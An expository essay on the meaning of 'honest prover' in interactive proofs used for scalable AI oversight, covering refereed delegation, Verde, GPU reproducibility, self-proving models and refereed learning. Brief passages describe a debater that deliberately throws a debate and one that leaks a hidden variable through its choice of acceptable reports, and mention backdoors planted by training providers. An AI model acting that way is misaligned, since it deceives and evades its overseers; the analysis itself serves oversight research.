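# What Counts as an Honest Prover When the Prover Is an AI System

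## What an honest prover is in a proof system

In computational complexity theory and cryptography, a proof system is a procedure that lets a weak party, the verifier, check the claims of a stronger one, the prover. The prover makes a claim and offers evidence for it. The verifier, which does not trust the prover, examines the evidence within a limited time, often asking questions, and then accepts or rejects the claim. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s, and cryptocurrencies and electronic voting now use proof systems descended from them. More recently, AI safety researchers have applied proof systems to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work too large or too hard for people to check directly. The AI system is the prover, and a person or a weaker, trusted model is the verifier.

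The guarantees of proof systems refer to an "honest prover". When a customer sends a program to a remote server, an honest server only has to run the program and report the result. An AI system that must answer a question and defend its answer also has to find the truth, so it can fail the verifier by not knowing it as well as by lying.

### Prover, verifier, witness and oracle

Suppose an AI model has read a contract of 400 clauses and claims that at least one of them is unenforceable. The client has no legal training and cannot afford to have a lawyer read the whole contract. The model names clause 212, and the client sends only that clause to a lawyer. The lawyer agrees that it is unenforceable, so the client accepts the claim. The model is the prover and the client is the verifier.

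The clause number, 212, is a witness, a piece of evidence that makes a true claim easy to check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal version, which starts with a fixed set of pairs (x, w). The claim about x is true exactly when the set contains a pair (x, w) for some w. In the example, x is the contract and w is the clause number.

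The lawyer is an oracle, which answers queries but whose workings the other parties cannot see. For Guan and colleagues, an oracle is a fixed function from strings of bits to a single bit, so its answer to a query does not depend on earlier queries. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses oracles to represent human judgment and outside databases such as the web, and one of its examples is a long legal contract. Real lawyers may be less consistent than a fixed function and answer the same question differently on different days. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a stochastic oracle, which draws a fresh random yes or no for every query, including repeated ones.

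The opposite claim, that all 400 clauses are enforceable, has no witness of this kind, because pointing to one good clause leaves 399 unexamined. Interaction can help prove some claims of this sort. Goldreich (2008) tells a story in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* in which Athena claims that nectar from the new silver-coated jars tastes worse than nectar from the old gold-decorated ones. Zeus has a servant pour a hundred glasses, choosing an old or a new jar at random each time, and Athena names the source of every glass. She could get one glass right by luck, but a hundred correct answers would be very unlikely if the nectar tasted the same.

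The mathematical counterpart uses two graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other, and that relabelling is a witness that they are isomorphic. To test the claim that they are not isomorphic, the verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels and sends the result to the prover, who has to say which graph it came from.

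### Completeness and soundness

Goldreich defines an interactive proof system for a set S of true claims by a verifier strategy V, a prover strategy P and two conditions:

- Completeness: for every x in S, V accepts with probability 1 after interacting with P on x.
- Soundness: for every x outside S and every prover strategy P*, V rejects with probability at least 1/2 after interacting with P* on x.

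The verifier V must finish in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the claim, but the prover P has no such limit. Running the procedure k times cuts the chance of accepting a false claim to 2^−k, so a hundred runs reduce it to about 8 in 10^31.

Other definitions allow errors in both completeness and soundness. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) uses c for the completeness error and s for the soundness error. With the honest prover, V accepts a true claim with probability at least 1 − c. With any prover, V accepts a false claim with probability at most s, which must be smaller than 1 − c.

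The graph protocol meets Goldreich's two conditions. If the graphs differ, a prover who compares the shuffled copy with both originals always names the right one. If they are the same, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so no prover can name the right one with probability greater than one half.

The honest prover, P, is a particular strategy that the designer of the proof system specifies along with the verifier, V. A strategy is just a function that takes the claim, the party's own coin tosses and the messages so far, and returns the next message. Beliefs and good intentions are not part of the definition. P appears only in the completeness condition. The soundness condition covers every prover strategy P*, including those of liars, broken machines and well-meaning provers that have made a mistake.

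The sumcheck protocol shows how specific P can be. The prover claims that the values of a polynomial p, added up over all combinations of its n variables, give the number v. In each round the honest prover sends the one-variable polynomial obtained by summing over every variable except the first. The verifier checks that polynomial against v, replaces the first variable with a random number and repeats the step on the shorter sum. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that the honest prover always succeeds, and that a prover with a false v succeeds with probability at most n·deg(p)/|F|, where deg(p) is the degree of p and |F| is the size of the finite number system. With 30 variables, degree 60 and 2^61 numbers, this bound is less than one in a quadrillion.

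Definitions differ on one detail that starts to matter when the prover is a real machine. Goldreich asks for a single P that works for all true claims. Chen and colleagues ask that for every true claim there exist an honest strategy, so the strategy may change with the claim. For provers with unlimited computing power the two versions amount to the same thing. For a limited prover they may not, since a strategy for one particular claim can have the answer built in, and the existence of such a strategy is no help to a model that still has to find the answer. (The protocols that Chen and colleagues construct do come with an honest prover that runs in polynomial time, so the gap is in the definition and not in their results.)

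If the only prover is dishonest, or honest but bad at its job, the verifier may reject true claims. This makes the system less useful, but it doesn't let false claims through more often, provided the verifier doesn't treat a rejection as proof that the claim is false. For example, a model that cannot tell the shuffled graphs apart will soon guess wrong, and the verifier will reject even though the graphs differ. The soundness condition does not protect a user who then concludes that the graphs are the same.

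### When the verdict depends on one honest prover

Adding a second prover does not by itself require assuming that either prover is honest. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) describes a protocol with two provers, and its soundness condition covers every pair of strategies they might use. The verifier does need an honesty assumption when it relies on one prover to expose the other.

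In refereed delegation, a client gives the same computation to several servers and settles their disagreements. According to the abstract of *Refereed delegation of computation*, the client gets the correct answer "as long as even a single server is honest". Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, apply the idea to a learner who has to choose the better of two opaque models. If either of the two provers follows the protocol, then whatever strategy the other uses, the chosen model's loss is at most α times the better model's loss plus η, with probability at least 1 − β. The guarantee therefore allows an arbitrary strategy for only one of the two provers.

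One of their simpler protocols shows this dependence. The learner draws sample points and sends them to both provers, who report the true value and each model's prediction at every point. If the reports differ, the learner looks up one disputed value itself and then relies on the prover who reported it correctly. If both provers report the same wrong values, the learner looks nothing up and may well choose the worse model. A bad prover in a single-prover system can stop the user from accepting a true claim, but two bad provers here can get a false claim accepted without any step of the protocol revealing it.

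Assuming that one of two provers is honest reduces how often a learner must look up the true value. Without provers, a learner that wants an error of at most 0.01 must look up the true value for each of on the order of 10,000 samples. With two provers, one of them honest, it needs a single look-up. In the motivating example of Canetti and colleagues, the models predict how proteins interact, and a look-up can mean making the proteins and imaging them under an electron microscope. In their high-precision setting, a learner with only one prover would need to look up the true value at almost every point in the domain.

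Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, has the same structure. Chen and colleagues list its assumptions: that the two systems have the right incentives to debate, that they are equally capable, and that one of them is truthful.

Canetti and colleagues think that guarantees like theirs often hold when both provers are self-interested, so long as their goals conflict, and they point to commercial uses of refereed delegation in which provers benefit from telling the truth. Rivalry makes it unlikely that both provers will agree on the same lie, but it does less to prevent shared mistakes. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) object in *State of the Art Report*, a survey of verified computation, that replicating a computation across servers only helps if the servers fail independently, and that cloud servers often run the same hardware and software. Two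 copies of one AI model have even more in common, and having a reason to point out each other's errors does not help them notice those errors.

### Four meanings of "honest", and ability

The literature uses "honest" and similar terms such as "truthful" for at least four different properties, and an AI system can have any one of them without the other three.

- Protocol-following means doing exactly what the protocol prescribes, which is how Canetti and colleagues use the word. Example: a model has to run a tax program and certify the result as the tax due; it runs the program to the letter, knows the program has a bug, and certifies the wrong figure without a word about it.
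- Sincere means saying what one believes, whether or not it is true. Example: a debater who has to defend a false medical claim believes the claim, argues for it wholeheartedly and ignores the word limit.
- Correct means giving the true answer, whatever one believes. The 2026 protocol for resolution refutations defines its honest provers this way. Example: a debater who has to argue that a bridge is safe, and thinks it is, decides to sabotage the debate by calling the bridge unsafe, which happens to be right.
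- Assigned the true side means that the protocol has given the prover the correct answer to defend. Guan and colleagues come close to this when they describe debate's truthful prover as one guaranteed to argue for the correct answer. Example: a debater who has to defend the true claim that a program halts, and believes it, throws the debate by insisting that the program runs forever.

These distinctions hardly matter in the completeness condition. The claim is true and P carries out its strategy perfectly, so P follows the protocol, gives correct answers and argues for the true side all at once. Sincerity does not apply, because P is a function and has no beliefs. A trained model can have some of these properties without the others. Sincerity is the hardest of the four to observe because it requires separately measuring what the model believes, which at least one benchmark attempts.

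Holland and colleagues treat honesty as a guarantee about the claim under assessment, and the safety of the whole interaction as a separate matter. They study a debater that wins while keeping its reports accurate enough for the protocol, but chooses among the acceptable reports to signal something about an unrelated hidden variable. The leak in each round can be small, but the total can still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

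Being capable is different from all four. A capable prover can, within its computing limits, find the true answer and defend it under the protocol. Formal definitions tend to give the prover this ability without comment. Goldreich's definition gives the prover unlimited computing power, and he notes that he knows of no efficient way to carry out the honest prover's part in the graph protocol. Guan and colleagues give the honest prover a witness as part of its input. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train neural networks as provers and verifiers, and they state openly that any prover in their games must be able to solve the problem on its own and that the verifiers must not be able to.

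Protocol-following can therefore require a great deal of ability. In the sumcheck example, if each of the 30 variables can be 0 or 1, the honest prover must sum over more than 500 million combinations to compute its first message. Canetti and colleagues show that a prover with no advance knowledge of the models or the truth may need exponentially many queries to follow their most precise protocols. In a single-prover system, a model that is willing and sincere but lacks the required ability will fail to prove some true claims. If a protocol relies on that model to catch a liar, the verifier can end up accepting the lie. So for each protocol, we need to ask which of the four properties its guarantee requires of the honest side, and how much ability it also assumes.

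## Honest servers that run a given program

In refereed delegation, the honest prover is a server that runs the client's program and answers a few questions about the run. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, designed the protocol for cloud computing customers who have a program and an input but not the machines to run it. If all the servers return the same result, the client accepts it. If they disagree, a referee, who can be the client, identifies which server departed from the program.

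A client could also take a majority vote, but then most of the servers would have to be honest. Refereed delegation needs only one honest server, even if all the others cooperate to deceive the client, and the client doesn't need to know which one it is. An honest server here is one that follows the protocol. In *VerSum* (2014), a system of this kind for computations over Bitcoin records, van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich assume that the client chooses only operators it believes to be honest. They worry that an attacker has broken into one of the machines, so a dishonest server may well have a trustworthy owner.

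### Finding one false step

The dispute procedure treats a run of the program as a sequence of states. A state is everything the machine holds at one moment, such as the contents of its memory. Each step turns one state into the next, and the program determines what the next state is. If two servers start in the same state and finish in different ones, at least one of them must have taken a false step somewhere in between. The referee finds such a step as follows:

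1. Each server commits to its state at the midpoint of the run by sending a hash, a short fingerprint of the state. Nobody can feasibly find two states with the same hash, so a server cannot change its story later.
2. If the two hashes match, the referee repeats the question for the second half of the run. If they differ, it does so for the first half.
3. When only one step remains, the servers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The referee executes that step and rejects any server whose result is wrong.

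Suppose the program has 2^30 steps, about a billion, and one of two servers takes a false step at number 700,000,000. The referee asks each server for a hash of its state after 536,870,912 steps, and the hashes match. After 805,306,368 steps they differ, and after 671,088,640 they match again. Each round halves the range of steps in dispute, so after 30 rounds only step 700,000,000 remains. The referee has received 60 hashes, about two kilobytes at 32 bytes each, and executes one step instead of a billion. A program a thousand times longer would need only about ten more rounds.

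The dishonest server gains nothing by changing its answers partway through the search. If it sent the correct hash for the state after 805,306,368 steps, its final result would still be false, so the search would move to the last quarter of the run and find a false step there.

The referee can execute one step without the machine's whole memory. Quin, a prototype that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built for ordinary Windows programs, stores the state in a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes. With a short list of those hashes, a server can prove that a particular piece of memory belongs to the state it committed to.

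The protocol is worth using only if an honest server does little more work than running the program. During a dispute, the server may have to re-run half of the program to reach the first midpoint, then a quarter, then an eighth. If it keeps the last state on which both sides agreed, the re-running adds up to less than one extra run, plus the hashing. *Two protocols for delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2012), by the same researchers, avoids the many rounds with a one-round protocol for a narrower class of computations, and its guarantee does not depend on hash functions.

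### A correct claim in dishonest hands

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions outside a main blockchain and posts the results there, has used much the same procedure since 2020. Parties deposit money to back a claimed result, and a program on the main blockchain acts as referee. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the original Arbitrum version as little different from the 2011 protocol, apart from a chess clock for each party and an allowance for attackers who temporarily block other people's messages. A party that runs out of time loses, so an honest party must also respond in time.

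In that version a party could back the correct result and still lose, for instance by deliberately letting its clock run out. Honest parties could not reliably recognise one another, so each had to put down a separate deposit and defend the correct result itself. An attacker could exploit this by having confederates back the correct result and then deliberately lose, one after another, to a partner who backed a false one. With N attackers this could delay the verdict by roughly 2N challenge periods. Each period had to last longer than messages could be blocked, and Alvarez and colleagues allow about a week for that.

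*BoLD* removes the weakness by having parties commit at the start to the entire history of the computation, not only its final state. At each halving, only one feasible reply is then consistent with the commitment, so anyone can take over the defence of a correct claim. The protocol still assumes that at least one honest party takes part, but a correct claim no longer depends on the conduct of the party that first posted it.

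### Verde and machine-learning programs

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) applies refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. A client who pays for training has good reason to check the work, since a lazy provider might stop early and a malicious one might plant a backdoor. A single server could rule this out with a cryptographic proof, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For a network of 125 million parameters (very small by current standards), proving one training step takes about 15 minutes.

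Before training starts, the client has to specify the initial weights, the training data, the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and the batch size. It also supplies the network as a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplications, in a set order. With all of this fixed, each training step has exactly one correct result.

If two servers return different trained models, the referee first looks for the earliest training step where their results differ. Hashing the full state after every step would be slow (about 15 seconds each time for an 8-billion-parameter model), so the servers save only some of the states, then re-run the disputed stretch and save states at shorter intervals. If the servers save 20 states in each pass, an honest server repeats less than 6% of the training. Saving 100 reduces this to less than 1.1%, but requires a few terabytes of storage for the 8-billion-parameter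 model.

Within the disputed training step, each server sends a list of hashes covering the inputs and outputs of every operator, and the referee finds the first operator where the lists differ. If the servers disagree about which operator belongs there, the referee checks the client's graph. If they disagree about an input, the referee checks a short hash proof. The referee has to run the operator itself only when the servers report different outputs from the same inputs, and this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Still, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that Verde is hard to use on a blockchain because its referee must hold the entire program and be able to perform large matrix multiplications.

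If all the servers are dishonest, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last one's wrong result, so Verde also depends on providers not colluding or failing together.

### When honest machines disagree

Verde also needs honest servers to get bit-for-bit identical results, which ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) do not guarantee. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and different GPUs split it differently.

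The order is only one source of disagreement. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list several others:

- Some chips multiply and add in one operation that rounds once, while others round twice.
- Apple GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, and Nvidia GPUs by default do not.
- Random number generators produce different sequences on different hardware, even from the same seed.
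- Changing the number of machines in a cluster usually changes the order in which the model sees its training data.

Following the standard for floating-point arithmetic does not solve the problem either. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), the specialised matrix units in Nvidia GPUs add numbers in ways specific to each design, even though individual operations follow the standard.

A protocol that compares hashes can't distinguish a difference in the last digit from a lie. If two honest servers used different GPUs, the referee would trace their disagreement to some matrix multiplication, compute it on its own hardware and find at least one of them dishonest. So "runs the program" is too loose a definition of honesty for these servers, and the specification also has to include the order of the additions.

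Arun and colleagues handle this with RepOps, a library that fixes the order of every sum that affects the result and lets the hardware do the rest in parallel. They compared it with the standard PyTorch software on Nvidia GPUs and measured the following increases in running time:

| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
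| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Since at least two servers have to do the job, training the 1-billion-parameter model takes about 3.3 times as much GPU time as an unchecked run on the A100, and about 9.5 times as much on the T4. That is a lot for a business that competes on price, though far less than a cryptographic proof would require. The tests used only one GPU per server and 32-bit numbers, whereas large models train on many GPUs, usually at lower precision.

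Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, where most of the Verde team worked, have since trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 GPUs for about four weeks, using a method that lets anyone replay a single training step on one ordinary machine, including an Apple laptop, and compare the result bit for bit. Training took about five times as long as it would have with optimized PyTorch. Partly for this reason, the model was trained on only a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and it scores lower on benchmarks.

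Reproducibility within one type of hardware has less overhead. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that a fixed order reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%, and that DeepSeek made the entire training software for its V4 model deterministic. The method in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) yields identical results for a model's linear layers on three generations of Nvidia GPU, but its performance on other manufacturers' chips is not yet known.

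*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) keeps the arithmetic unchanged but relaxes the definition of an honest result. A server passes if the output of each operator lies within a tolerance for rounding error, which adds only 0.3% to the response time of an 8-billion-parameter model. In a dispute, the last operator can be checked in two ways. One check uses the largest rounding error theoretically possible. It takes little computation, but attackers who stayed inside the limit changed the model's answer in up to 2.4% of attempts. The other uses tolerances measured on real GPUs, which are 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models. It stopped every attack and flagged no honest run, but it relies on a vote by a committee whose majority must be honest. Saving computation therefore means giving up the one-honest-server guarantee in the cases that go to the committee.

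### "The model said this" and "this is true"

Suppose a client asks two servers to run the same language model on the question of whether two medicines are safe to take together, and fixes the weights, prompt, random seed and arithmetic. Both servers return "yes", but the model is wrong. Since the servers agree, the client accepts the answer. The protocol has worked properly, because it checks only whether this model outputs "yes" with this prompt and seed. Completeness and soundness are about that claim, not about whether the medicines are safe together.

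Suppose a pharmacist operates one of the servers, sees the mistake, and changes the output to "no". The referee would trace the disagreement to the step where the pharmacist intervened and reject that server, even though its answer is medically right. Under the definition of refereed delegation, the pharmacist's server is dishonest and the server that returned the dangerous wrong answer is honest.

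Canetti and colleagues make a similar distinction in their work on refereed learning. They describe existing refereed delegation protocols as suited to "fully specified deterministic computations" whose inputs the verifier can read in full. They consider methods for verifying computations ill-suited to assessing a model's accuracy, even when the model's code is available, so their own protocols give the learner access to the true values. An audit of training has the same limit. Donaghy and colleagues say their audit guarantees that a model was trained exactly as declared but does not remove its biases. If the published training data contain a false statement about a drug, every training step will still pass the audit.

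Knowing which model produced an answer is still useful. Yao and colleagues worry about providers who quietly substitute a smaller model or reduce its numerical precision to save money. If independent testers have found that a model answers 95% of questions about drug interactions correctly, the client can rely on that figure only if the answer came from that model. Refereed delegation can establish that it did, but the evidence about accuracy has to come from elsewhere.

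A client can also choose a program whose output settles the question, such as one that adds up a company's accounts or checks a mathematical proof. A faithful run then shows that the total is right for the figures supplied, or that the proof is valid. For this to work, someone must first have specified what a right answer is, in enough detail for a machine to follow. The client with the question about the two medicines has turned to a language model because it has no such program.

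An honest server therefore needs enough memory and speed to run the program, but no judgement. The client can estimate beforehand how much of each it needs. Arun and colleagues, for instance, did not train the 8-billion-parameter model in full because their GPUs lacked the memory. A server that is too small will usually crash or miss its deadline, which is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer.

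The dispute procedure fails when the servers can choose how they answer. Suppose they run different language models on the question about the medicines, and one returns "yes" and the other "no". Both started from the same question, but no rule determines what the next state should be. A binary search would lead the referee to the first step where the two programs differed, and executing that step again would not show which answer is true.

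## Provers that must find the answer

No program settles whether two medicines are safe together. Satisfiability is an easier case to study, because a machine can check a proposed answer exactly and all the difficulty lies in finding one. A satisfiability problem gives a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and asks whether some choice of values meets them all. For example:

- x is true or y is true.
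- x is false or z is true.
- y is false or z is false.

Making x and z true and y false meets all three conditions. This assignment is a witness, and the verifier can check it by reading each condition once. A prover can find it by trying all eight combinations. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Good solvers avoid trying most of them, but every known method takes exponential time on some inputs.

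Suppose a hospital asks an AI model whether any nursing rota satisfies all of its 2,000 staffing rules. One does, and the model believes so and says so, but it cannot find the rota. The hospital has no reason to accept the claim, so completeness fails. Because the honest prover in this proof system is the one that sends a valid rota, the model is not an honest prover, even though its claim is sincere and true.

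Telling the prover that a solution exists doesn't remove the difficulty of finding it either. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2020) shows that if there is a source of random problems whose solutions are hard to find, there is also a source that produces only solvable problems that are still hard to solve. So a protocol that assigns a prover the true side doesn't ensure that the prover can prove it.

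### Claims without a short witness

The opposite claim, that no assignment meets the conditions, is harder to prove. Solvers can write out a proof that a formula is unsatisfiable, but Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) note in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that such proofs may take up hundreds of gigabytes, and in extreme cases hundreds of terabytes. A client with a laptop cannot read a proof that large.

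Interaction solves the client's half of the problem. Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, implies that any yes-or-no question a computer can settle with polynomial memory, however long it takes, has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. Unsatisfiability is one of these questions. To prove a formula unsatisfiable, the parties turn it into a polynomial that equals 1 at every satisfying assignment and 0 at every other. The polynomial's sum over all assignments is the number of solutions, and the prover uses the sumcheck protocol to show that this sum is zero.

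For a formula with 100 variables, the verifier checks 100 short rounds. The honest prover's sum was already long with 30 variables. With 100, the prover must sum over 2^99 assignments for the first message alone, which would take 20,000 years at 10^18 additions per second.

According to Czerner and colleagues, the classical provers typically construct the complete truth table, so they take exponential time even on formulas that a good solver settles immediately. A prover that is fast on every unsatisfiable formula probably cannot exist, since randomised algorithms could then quickly solve satisfiability and every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. The alternative is to say more precisely how much ability the honest prover needs.

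### Provers that run in polynomial time

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum took the strictest approach, requiring the honest prover to run in polynomial time and the verifier in almost linear time, little more than the time it takes to read the input. Goldreich's *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (2017) surveys the systems that meet both requirements.

One of his examples is the claim that a network contains no group of t members who are all connected to one another. For a network of 1,000 people and groups of five, the claim reduces to a sum with about 10^15 terms. The honest prover adds these up, which is a large computation but feasible for a large computer. The verifier's work is roughly proportional to the 500,000 pairs of people in the network. Soundness still holds against cheaters with unlimited computing power.

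Doubly-efficient proofs are limited to problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time, because anyone could solve a problem that has such a proof by simulating both the prover and the verifier. These proofs save the verifier time, but they cannot give it answers that are infeasible to compute. The honest prover has a known procedure to run, much like the servers in refereed delegation.

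### Provers that keep pace with a known algorithm

Czerner and colleagues allow the prover to take exponential time, but only when solving the problem takes that long too. They call a protocol competitive with an algorithm if, on every input x of length n, the honest prover runs in time at most T(x) multiplied by a polynomial in n, where T(x) is the algorithm's running time on x.

Their protocol is competitive with a version of the Davis-Putnam procedure, a method for satisfiability from the 1960s. The procedure eliminates variables one at a time. If one condition is "x or y" and another is "not x or z", together they imply "y or z", which no longer contains x. After making all such combinations for x, the procedure sets aside the conditions that contain x and moves on to the next variable. If it derives a condition that nothing can meet, the formula is unsatisfiable.

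To let a verifier check this without reading every step, the researchers encode each intermediate formula as a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "x or y" becomes (1 − x)(1 − y), which is 1 when an assignment violates the condition and 0 otherwise. "Not x or not z" becomes x³z³. Cubing leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, but this unusual encoding gives every step of the procedure a matching operation on polynomials, which the standard encodings do not. The verifier can then test the steps at random points, where two different polynomials rarely agree.

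In their experiments, the prover was slower by a nearly constant factor than one that just writes out the proof, and the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster. However, modern solvers are several orders of magnitude faster than Davis-Putnam, and the researchers say their method does not extend to those solvers.

The approach already works better in model checking, which determines whether a system, such as a circuit design, has a stated property. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, built a model checker whose prover took between 1 and 2.8 times as long as its solver. The verifier never took more than 3.6 seconds, although the prover could run for up to 15 minutes. The chance of missing a false result was at most about one in four million. The solver was on average almost six times slower than NuSMV, an existing model checker.

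A competitive protocol ensures that a prover with enough computing power to solve the problem with the given algorithm also has enough to prove the answer. This guarantee helps less when the prover reached the answer another way. A language model that correctly judged a formula unsatisfiable from its general structure would still need computation on the scale of the Davis-Putnam procedure to convince the verifier.

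### Being right without being able to prove it

A prover needs to be able to decide whether a claim is true. Bellare and Goldwasser (1992) asked in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* whether that ability is enough to prove the claim. They also used the word "competitive", but in a different sense, for an honest prover that runs in polynomial time when it can consult an oracle that decides whether any claim of the relevant type is true.

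A prover can find a solution to any satisfiable formula using only an oracle that decides whether formulas are satisfiable. For the three conditions at the start of this section, the prover first sets x to true and asks whether the remaining conditions can still be met. They can, so it keeps that value. It then sets y to true, and the oracle answers no because z would have to be both true and false, so y must be false. One more question determines z. A formula with 300 variables needs about 300 questions, each of which rules out half of the remaining assignments.

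Other problems may not work this way. A number x is a quadratic residue modulo N if it is the remainder when some square y² is divided by N (with x and y sharing no factor with N). For example, 16 is a residue modulo 21 because 10² = 100 = 4 × 21 + 16, while 5 is not. To prove that x is not a residue, a prover only needs to recognise residues. The verifier picks a random r and secretly chooses whether to send r² or x·r², and the prover identifies which it received, as with the shuffled graphs. To prove that x is a residue, the prover can send y, but every method of proof Bellare and Goldwasser knew of required the ability to factor N. A prover that recognised residues perfectly might therefore be unable to prove that a particular number was one.

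This example is only a candidate, since someone may find an easier proof. But under an unproved assumption about very long computations, Bellare and Goldwasser showed that some problems with short witnesses have no competitive proof system, even if the parties can exchange many messages and toss coins. If the assumption is right, a model could answer every question of some type correctly and still lack the ability that completeness requires.

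### Models that learn to prove their answers

The gap between answering and proving also appears in trained models. In his MIT lecture *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026) asked where the honest prover for a learned model would come from in practice. He proposed training the model to prove that its own output is correct. Paradise had worked out the theory with Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024).

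They start with an ordinary verifier V, which has a soundness error s and an honest prover that succeeds on every input. They do not expect the trained model to match that prover. Instead they define the model's verifiability as

Pr[V accepts the model's answer y after interacting with the model],

where the input x comes from a distribution μ, such as the questions users typically ask. A model is β-self-proving if this probability is at least β. Completeness thus becomes an average over inputs, while soundness still holds for every input and every prover. It follows that the model is correct with probability at least β − s.

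The experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose the model outputs 4 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 60. Its proof is the pair 2 and −7, which satisfies 2 × 212 − 7 × 60 = 4. Any number that divides both 212 and 60 must also divide 4, so no common divisor can be larger than 4. The verifier checks only that this equation holds and that 4 divides both numbers, and it never accepts a wrong answer.

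Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answer | Answer proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers with proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

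The model in the second row gave about 988 correct answers and proved about 603 of them. The verifier rejected about 397 answers, of which about 385 were correct. Nobody would suspect so small a model of withholding proofs, so the natural explanation is that it could not produce them. A user who took a rejection to mean the answer was wrong would be mistaken about 97% of the time.

Showing the model the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the proof, closed most of the gap. The model also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than the training examples showed, so it did more than copy the steps.

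Training on proofs requires a stock of interactions that the verifier accepted, which usually means that an efficient honest prover already exists. Sometimes these interactions can be produced without one, by choosing an assignment first and then writing conditions that it meets. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn patterns specific to how the problems were generated, rather than how to solve problems in general. Reinforcement learning needs no existing honest prover, because it rewards the model whenever the verifier accepts, but the model has to succeed occasionally from the start. It was also slower here, taking four million iterations compared with 100,000 for the other methods. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of the same idea.

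The guarantee also relies on a verifier that a person wrote for one task and proved sound. Hammond and Adam-Day contrast this with their own trained verifiers, which can handle tasks for which nobody can write a checker. These verifiers have no proof of soundness against every prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. People, however, can misapply even a sound procedure.

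### Provers that compare two models

Refereed learning, in which two provers help a learner choose the better of two models, demands more. The difficulty of following Canetti and colleagues' protocols depends on how precise the learner wants to be.

Suppose the learner will accept a model whose error rate is at most 1.1 times the better model's plus one percentage point. Ignoring constant factors, the honest prover then has to run both models on about 10,000 inputs and find the true answer for about 100 of them. If finding each true answer takes a laboratory experiment, the prover needs a laboratory.

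The task changes if the learner drops the extra percentage point. Two very good models may differ on only a handful of inputs, and random samples will almost never include one. The learner needs samples from the inputs on which the models disagree, and it relies on the provers to find them. To keep the provers truthful, the protocol has them settle totals, such as the number of disagreements, as follows:

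1. One prover states the total for all possible inputs and for each half of them.
2. The other prover names a half for which the stated figure is false, if there is one.
3. They repeat this within the chosen half until only one input remains, and the learner checks that input itself.

If a total is false, the figure for at least one half must also be false, so a prover that can always spot the false half will expose a liar. With 100-bit inputs, this takes 100 rounds. The process resembles the search for a false step in refereed delegation, but there the honest server has already run the program. Here the honest prover must know the correct total for half of all possible inputs, or about 6 × 10^29. If it guesses and names a half whose figure is correct, the final check passes and the false total stands. Debate has a related problem, in which neither side can locate a flaw.

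Canetti and colleagues show that no protocol can avoid this burden in general. Suppose each of the two models outputs 1 on a single secret input and 0 everywhere else, and one of them is exactly right. A prover that can only query the models cannot tell which is better until it happens to query one of the two secret inputs. Reading the models' code does not solve the problem either, because a protocol that avoided the burden this way could be used to tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. For example, if one model evaluates a formula and the other always outputs 0, they disagree exactly on the satisfying assignments.

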